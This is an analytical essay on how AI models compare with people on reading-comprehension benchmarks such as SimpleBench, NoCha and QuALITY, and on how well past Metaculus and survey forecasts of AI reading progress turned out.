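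One kind of error on this test is clearly a failure to read. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise. For example, in an old riddle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. If the question gives him a boat with room for all three, a model that makes this error still describes the original seven crossings, although one is enough. People make such errors too. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four raters answered with the name of a real treaty.

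### Two tests that people used to win

In a 2024 study, Dentella and colleagues gave seven leading models short questions about who did what to whom. According to *SIGNAL*, a later paper on language and the brain, people outperformed the models, and the models' errors didn't look like human ones. This looked like strong evidence that models lacked basic comprehension.

In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) doubted that the questions were simple. One item used a mix of active and passive sentences to state that Cleo kissed Alice and that Mary kissed them both, then asked whether anyone had kissed Mary. The expected answer is no. Rakshit and colleagues gave the questions to 120 new people. Those who could look back at the text got 85% right, compared with about 90% in the original study. Those who saw the question only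 after the text disappeared got 73%. Dentella and colleagues had counted two very easy attention checks towards the human score, which explains part of the difference from the original study, but these checks made up only 5% of the trials and added less than a point.

Rakshit and colleagues argue that the 73% is the better measure of human comprehension, since people normally take in language once, in order. That is true of speech, but careful readers look back, so the 85% is the fairer figure for reading. OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-5 beat both figures. People and the weaker models both did worse on questions about kissing, hugging and greeting, where it is natural to assume that the other person did the same.

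The marking had also made the models look worse. Rakshit and colleagues asked another group of people to judge 840 of the models' written answers. At least 80% of the judges accepted 191 answers that the original study had marked wrong, and rejected 54 that it had marked right. In one case, the original study marked a model wrong for replying that the text didn't give enough information to tell whether Molly hugged John, because the answer in the key was "no".

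Models took longer to match people on SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning with many trick questions. In an invented question of this kind, Jonas puts three snowballs in his coat pocket, sits through a two-hour film and then gives one to Marta. How many are left? The answer is none, because the snowballs have melted, but simple subtraction gives two. When the test was new, SimpleBench listed OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7% and people at 83.7%. By June 2026, Claude Fable had reached 81.9%, according to the newsletter writer Doroshenko. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's record of the leaderboard on 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%.

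The human score comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, chance alone could move the score by about five points either way, so the leading models are level with these people and not clearly ahead. *SimpleBench*, a guide to the test by the research group Epoch AI, calls the human score provisional. It also reports that models are told to pick "the most realistic answer", which hints that the obvious calculation may be a trap.

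The rate of improvement is more informative than the final lead. If each question counts as an opponent, going from 41.7% to 86.6% in two years is a gain of about 380 Elo points, or 190 a year, which is near the top of the range for RACE and MMLU. Writing questions to exploit models' weaknesses lowered their initial scores but didn't slow their later progress.

### Long texts and the clock

On long texts, whether models outscore people depends heavily on how much time the people get. LongBench v2, which Bai and colleagues published in December 2024, has 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. Human experts limited to 15 minutes per question scored 53.7%, and o1-preview scored 57.7%.

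The experts had 15 minutes for each text, enough to read 3,750 words at 250 words a minute. That is less than half of the shortest text, and the longest would take 133 hours. They must have searched and skimmed, so o1-preview beat people who hadn't read the material in full. Its lead of about 20 questions could also be luck. The comparison is useful to an employer who has 15 minutes to spend on each document, but it can't show that a model understands a long text better than someone who has read it. QuALITY is a fairer test because its articles and stories are short enough for people to finish.

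NoCha, a test that Karpinska and colleagues published in 2024, sets no time limit for people. Readers of recently published novels wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about them, one true and one false. A model must label both correctly to get the point, so guessing earns 25%. Because the books were new, a model couldn't rely on reviews and study guides from its training data. The readers found the task easy, while the best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of the pairs right. If its errors on the two claims were independent, it judged about 75% of single claims correctly. Models did better when one sentence in the book was enough to check a claim than when the answer depended on the whole story.

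People who had finished the book therefore easily beat the models of 2024, while people without time to read did slightly worse than a model. Both results are old. The leading models have since doubled o1-preview's score on SimpleBench, and GPT-4o is even older than o1-preview, so GPT-4o's result on NoCha is a poor guide to how well current models follow a novel. But NoCha's method is the right one for determining when AI reading becomes superhuman, because it compares models with people who have read the text.

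### A delay or a different set of errors

Models' odd failures are disappearing fast on Humanity's First Exam as a whole. GPT-6 Astra failed 16.6% of the families, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra failed 7.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 50.3%, and Fable 5.2 failed 26.3%. The two models in each pair came out within months of each other. If these failures were holding models back, they should be disappearing more slowly than other errors.

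Most of that progress was in vision, though. In reasoning and language, GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.2 passed Fable 5.1 by less than two points. This could be the start of a plateau in the part of the test closest to reading, or it could equally come from one or two families with a disputed answer, since each family is worth more than five points. A larger test of implied meaning, with as many questions as the vision category, would settle which.

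The rest of the evidence suggests that models make different errors from people more than that they lag behind them. Across 19 kinds of question, Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do well on the kinds people got wrong most often, with a correlation of −0.64. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always solve. Such a model can match or beat people's scores without being equivalent to a person, and it could surpass the best readers on most texts while still misreading an altered riddle. Chess programs also had odd weaknesses when they surpassed the world champion.

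Odd errors may still make people wait longer before they can rely on a model's reading. Suppose a model misreads one clause in 1,000 and a good lawyer one in 200. In a contract with 300 clauses, the model has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake and the lawyer a 78% chance. The model is the better reader, but its mistakes may be harder to catch. A colleague checking the lawyer's work knows which clauses are tricky, but when checking the model's work may not think to look at an easy clause that it got wrong. A second model may not catch the error either, because models make some of the same mistakes. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three.

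## How forecasts of reading ability have turned out

Some people have forecast, with dates and numbers, how quickly AI would learn to read. Comparing their forecasts with the outcomes shows whether progress was faster or slower than informed people expected, but not how long AI takes to go from average-adult to superhuman ability. Most forecasts specifically about reading come from Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the answers to questions about the future. Metaculus combines their estimates and later records the true answer.

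### Forecasts about SuperGLUE

In August 2019, a month after models passed the human baseline on GLUE, forecasters began answering Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019). The target was a score of 90 on SuperGLUE, just above the human baseline of 89.8. The 74 forecasters gave a model an 85% chance of reaching it, but none reached that score by the deadline.

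Their confidence was understandable. The best score had been 71.5 in May 2019, and Google's T5 model reached about 89 that October. A straight line through those two scores reaches 90 within weeks, but models took another 14 months to pass the human baseline. The usual shrinking of gains near 100% doesn't explain the miss, because a line through the log-odds of the two scores also reaches 90 within weeks. Leaderboard scores jump when somebody enters a much better system, so a line through two scores a few months apart mostly measures one jump.

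Forecasters then erred slightly in the other direction. The median forecast for the Metaculus question *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline* was 11 March 2021, but a model did so ten weeks earlier, on 30 December 2020. That date fell just inside the middle half of the forecasts, which ran from 26 December to late June.

The most accurate forecast was also the easiest. MetaculusOutlooks (2020), a Metaculus account, asked what the SuperGLUE record would be in mid-June 2021. Forecasters expected 90.5, and the record was 90.4. But they could update their forecasts until mid-February, six weeks after a model had scored 90.3, passing the human baseline. By then, they only had to predict that the record would change little on a nearly saturated test.

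Metaculus' *When will AI achieve superhuman few-shot performance on SuperGLUE?* (2020) has been much harder to settle. It concerns models that see only a few worked examples of each task, which is closer to what the crowd workers got. The median forecast was June 2023, but the question was still unresolved in August 2025. This is weak evidence that models can't do it, because by 2023 developers were reporting results on harder tests and few had a reason to return to SuperGLUE.

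Forecasts of when models would reach the human level on SuperGLUE were off by eight months in one direction and ten weeks in the other. These errors are small compared with the decades that game programs took to go from average-adult to superhuman play. But that human level is the score of a panel of crowd workers, so even a perfect forecast would only have predicted when models would outscore that panel.

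### How QuALITY tests longer reading

Metaculus also has forecasts for a more demanding test, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about science fiction stories, magazine articles and other non-fiction. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, and take about a quarter of an hour to read. Freelance writers, most of whom had a background in literature or teaching, read each passage in full before writing questions about it. One question is how a woman called Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. The right answer is that she is sorry she reacted before watching all of it, and one wrong option is that she is upset that it glorifies the military.

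Pang and colleagues sorted the questions by how well people could answer them in a hurry:

1. Five workers read the question and its four options without the passage.
2. They got the passage for 40 seconds, which was long enough to skim it or search for a keyword, and then had 5 seconds to choose.
3. Other workers read the whole passage with no time limit and answered the same question.
4. If most of the hurried workers were wrong but the unhurried ones agreed on an answer, the question went into the hard subset.

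About half of the QuALITY questions were classed as hard, meaning hard to answer by skimming but not necessarily hard to interpret. The unhurried workers thought only 26% of these hard questions needed a third or more of the passage. *L-Eval* (2023), a later collection of long-text tests that reused some of the stories, also found that a reader could answer most QuALITY questions from a few extracted paragraphs.

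People answered 93.5% of all the questions correctly and 89.1% of the hard ones. The best model of 2021 got 55.4% overall, and a similar model that wasn't given the passages got 43.3%, so the models were making little use of them.

The human figure is again a majority vote, here of three workers on 367 questions. If the workers' mistakes were independent, each would need to get only about 80% of the hard questions right for the majority to reach 89.1%. Their mistakes surely overlapped somewhat, so a typical worker probably scored between 80% and 89%. Only about 160 of the 367 questions were hard, so chance could move the 89.1% by about five points either way.

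### The forecast for 2025

In *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022), Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, asked in February 2022 how well the best system would do by 1 January 2025. The question was meant to inform AI strategy, according to *Impactful Forecasting Prize for forecast writeups on curated Metaculus questions*, which offered $4,000 for the best explanations of such forecasts.

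The SAT-style score takes away a third of a point for each wrong answer, as the American college entrance exam used to:

score = (right answers − wrong answers / 3) / number of questions

Skipped questions count as zero, and each wrong answer loses a third of a point. With four options, someone who guesses gets one right answer for every three wrong ones on average, and so scores zero. The best system on the leaderboard got 77.3% of the hard questions right. Out of 1,000 questions, that is 773 right and 227 wrong, so it loses 75.7 points and ends with 697.3, or a score of 69.7. The human panel's 89.1% works out the same way to about 85.4.

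The median forecast was 80.6, equivalent to an accuracy of about 85%, so the 36 forecasters expected models to come close to the human panel without matching it. According to Metaculus, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 71.4 to 89.3, so the result of 69.7 was lower than most forecasters thought likely.

On its face, this is the best evidence in any of these forecasts that reading improved more slowly than people expected. Yet Pang and colleagues did not publish the answers to the test set, so a model gets an official score only if somebody submits its answers. A language research group at New York University keeps the leaderboard, NYU MLL's *QuALITY*, and last updated it in September 2024. The dates of the leading entries look odd for a measure of ability:

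| Date | Leading system | Accuracy on hard questions | SAT-style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | DeBERTaV3 with selected excerpts | 46.1% | 28.1 |
| May 2022 | CoLISA | 54.7% | 39.6 |
| June 2023 | GPT-4 with RAPTOR | 76.2% | 69.3 |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o with RAPTOR | 77.3% | 69.7 |

Counting each question as an opponent, the record rose by about 150 Elo points a year from December 2021 to June 2023, similar to the rates on RACE and MMLU. At that pace, models would have passed the human panel around mid-2024. But over the 15 months after June 2023, the record rose by less than 10 points a year. Either models suddenly stopped getting better at reading while still improving at most other things, or people stopped submitting their best systems.

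Several facts suggest that scores on QuALITY's main leaderboard depended on which systems were submitted. QuALITY's questions are also part of SCROLLS, a collection of tests with its own leaderboard. In May 2023 the best accuracy there was 48.1% on the full test set, while the main leaderboard already listed 62.3%. The questions were the same, so the 14-point gap came entirely from which systems had been entered on each leaderboard. The top two systems on the main leaderboard also used RAPTOR, which gives the model selected pieces and summaries of a passage rather than the whole text. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) later found that OpenAI's models did best on QuALITY when given the full document. The main leaderboard also has no entry for o1-preview, which beat the best model that answered directly by more than seven points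 on *LongBench v2* (2025).

Some of the gap may still have been real. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, did poorly on whole novels in NoCha that year. Its accuracy on QuALITY's hard questions was 12 points below the panel's, and better access to the text might not have closed that whole gap. But a single worker with 80% accuracy would have an SAT-style score of about 73, so the system may already have been close to the level of one ordinary careful reader.

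Forecasters could also have anticipated the answer, because the question stayed open until 2 January 2025, more than three months after the final entry. The combined forecast was still 11 points too high. Perhaps people expected a late submission, or perhaps most of them had made a forecast years earlier and never updated it. The forecast on the same site was much closer for *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024), which covers a set of difficult science questions on which AI companies regularly publish results. The forecast was 87.6 and the outcome was 87.7.

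More recent results don't settle the matter. No leading model of 2025 or 2026 is on the leaderboard, and researchers now mostly use QuALITY to compare methods for choosing which parts of a text to show a model. In *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (2026), the new method averaged 72.0% when the model could see only 1,024 tokens, about a fifth of a typical passage. That result tests the search method and is only weak evidence of how well a current model reads a whole story. Running a current model on the full passages would cost little, since the whole test set has only 116 of them.

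Another group of forecasters made the opposite mistake about QuALITY. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people, some of them experts and others superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, language models did better on QuALITY than the participants had anticipated. Superforecasters had given the outcome a 20.1% chance and the AI experts 43.5%. Since the tournament's forecasts and the other group's missed in opposite directions on the same benchmark, we can't learn much about reading from either error without knowing how optimistic the group was to begin with.

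### Forecasts for 2030 and 2040

Metaculus has two longer-range versions of the QuALITY question. For 2030, the median of 11 forecasters in February 2025 was 97.0, with the middle half of forecasts between 93.1 and 98.9. For 2040, the median of 22 forecasters was 98.2 in autumn 2024, and the median had risen to 99.1 by November 2025.

Both forecasts are far above the human panel's 85.4. A model scoring 97.0 would be about 97.8% accurate and make a fifth as many mistakes as the panel. The figures are fragile because there were few forecasters, but the group still expected models to be well past people five years later, even though its 2025 forecast had just turned out 11 points too high. Presumably they, too, did not attribute the miss to the models.

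The answer key may not be reliable enough to allow such scores. The test set has 1,044 hard questions, and a score of 99.1 allows about seven mistakes on them. In the human trial, workers marked 1.5% of all questions as ambiguous or unanswerable, which would be about 16 of the 1,044. L-Eval also corrected or deleted some QuALITY questions because of annotation errors. A flawless reader would match the key on some of the doubtful questions by luck, but would probably score no higher than 99.1. The 2030 forecast allows about 23 mistakes and is more plausible.

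These forecasts could also be wrong because they depend on leaderboard submissions. If nobody submits a better system, the record in 2030 will still be 69.7, however well models read by then.

### Games came late and language came early

AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2016, and again in 2022, when AI would reach a long list of milestones, including some in games and language. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, reviewed the results in *Language models surprised us* (Planned Obsolescence, 2023). She found that the 2016 forecasts were fairly good overall, but that progress had been slower than the researchers expected in games and robotics and faster in language, in which she includes programming. For example, they expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python in about 2026, and it did so in 2021.

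Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a magazine article on the same surveys, rates the 2016 group's forecasts even more favorably. The 352 researchers correctly expected AI to write high school history essays by about 2023. The article counts one clear failure, where the outcome fell outside the range they were 90% sure of. They had been confident that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds, and it hadn't.

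The 2022 group was much less accurate about language. A few months before ChatGPT came out, they thought AI was years away from writing a good history essay or answering easily searchable questions better than an expert. Cotra judged that models did both within months. The group's forecast about essays was worse than the one researchers made in 2016, despite six more years of evidence.

These errors are evidence against the idea that AI progress in language is unusually slow, at least compared with what specialists expected. But they don't show that language is easier than games. After 2016 companies spent billions of dollars on language models, and nobody spent anything comparable on AI that plays Angry Birds. The researchers may have judged the difficulty of both tasks correctly but misjudged how much would be spent on each.

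Forecasters have also underestimated progress in contests about test scores. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, organised one in which superforecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022. It rose to 68%, which in log-odds is nearly twice the predicted gain. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, they predicted a score of about 13%, and the result was 50%. Almost all of the gain on MATH came from a single paper published the day before the deadline, so with a slightly earlier deadline their forecast would have looked far too optimistic. After seeing these results, Steinhardt made his own predictions for the following year, and both outcomes were near the middle of his range.

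Progress in mathematics surprised forecasters more than progress in reading did. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the eventual outcomes on MATH and MMLU a 9.3% and a 7.2% chance, compared with 20.1% for QuALITY. They gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. These results fit the view that training with checkable rewards speeds up progress in mathematics more than in reading, but the difference could also arise because an out-of-date leaderboard kept the recorded QuALITY score low.

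Even specialists who had expected language to be hard for AI changed their minds. Douglas Hofstadter, who had objected in 2006 that Einstein belonged far to the right of the village idiot on a scale of intelligence, used to think it would be "hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind". Cotra quotes him saying that progress in translation, difficult questions and poetry had caught him completely off guard.

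### Later surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, describes a larger survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The 2,778 researchers surveyed gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment processing website or fine-tune a language model by itself. They expected most milestones sooner than respondents had in 2022. AI Impacts reported that the expected time until AI could write a bestselling novel fell by more than half, which put the date around 2030. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' forecast for when machines could do every task better than people had moved by only about a year.

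By 2025, forecasters who followed AI closely were no longer consistently too cautious about benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews the predictions of 421 people, most of them early in AI careers and expecting rapid progress. They forecast the best scores on five tests for the end of 2025:

| Test | What the AI has to do | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
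|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Solve machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Solve cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Carry out simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Solve extremely hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so predicting next year's scores correctly didn't depend on being right about the longer run. The same forecasters predicted that the leading AI companies would have revenue of $16 billion a year, but it reached $30.4 billion.

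None of the five is a reading test. A model has to understand a fault report before it can fix the software, but most of the difficulty is in other parts of the task. The large expert surveys cover writing, translating and programming rather than reading, except for the OECD's exercise on adult literacy. The forecasts about reading cover only two benchmarks, each with a single human level, and some overestimated progress while others underestimated it.

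### Forecasting the climb from average to best

A useful forecast would estimate when models will pass an average adult at reading and when they will pass the best readers. None of the Metaculus questions does this, but their failures suggest how to write one that does.

Extending the current trend is a reasonable starting point for a forecast. Across 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, on subjects from hydrogen prices to AI, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that continued the trend. Some forecasters who underestimated Cybench had ignored the trend because the tasks seemed hard. But the trend has to cover several years, or one large jump will dominate it, as T5's did on SuperGLUE.

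A forecast also needs to state which people AI is being compared with. RE-Bench does this well, because a score of 1 means the level of human experts. A forecast of 85 on QuALITY is close to the human score of 85.4, but that score came from three people voting rather than from a single reader. Measuring a crossing time requires two human levels, one for ordinary adults and one for expert readers.

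Once researchers have measured how a typical adult and the best of a group of editors score on QuALITY's hard questions, they can estimate how long models take to get from one score to the other. Suppose the adult got 80% right and the editor 96%. In log-odds, those scores are 1.4 and 3.2, a gap of 1.8. Models gained about 0.9 a year from 2021 to 2023, so at that rate they would close the gap in two years. If progress near the top were half as fast, they would take four.

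The calculation is invalid if the editor's 96% is already at the noise ceiling. Forecasters can forget such limits even when they are stated. Some people predicted RE-Bench scores above the highest possible score, which is about 1.82.

Finally, someone has to run the test. A forecasting site could agree in advance to pay for testing the strongest available models on fixed dates, with the full text provided. For QuALITY's test set, each model would read about 600,000 tokens if it answered all the questions on a passage together, which is less text than some single documents in LongBench v2 contain.
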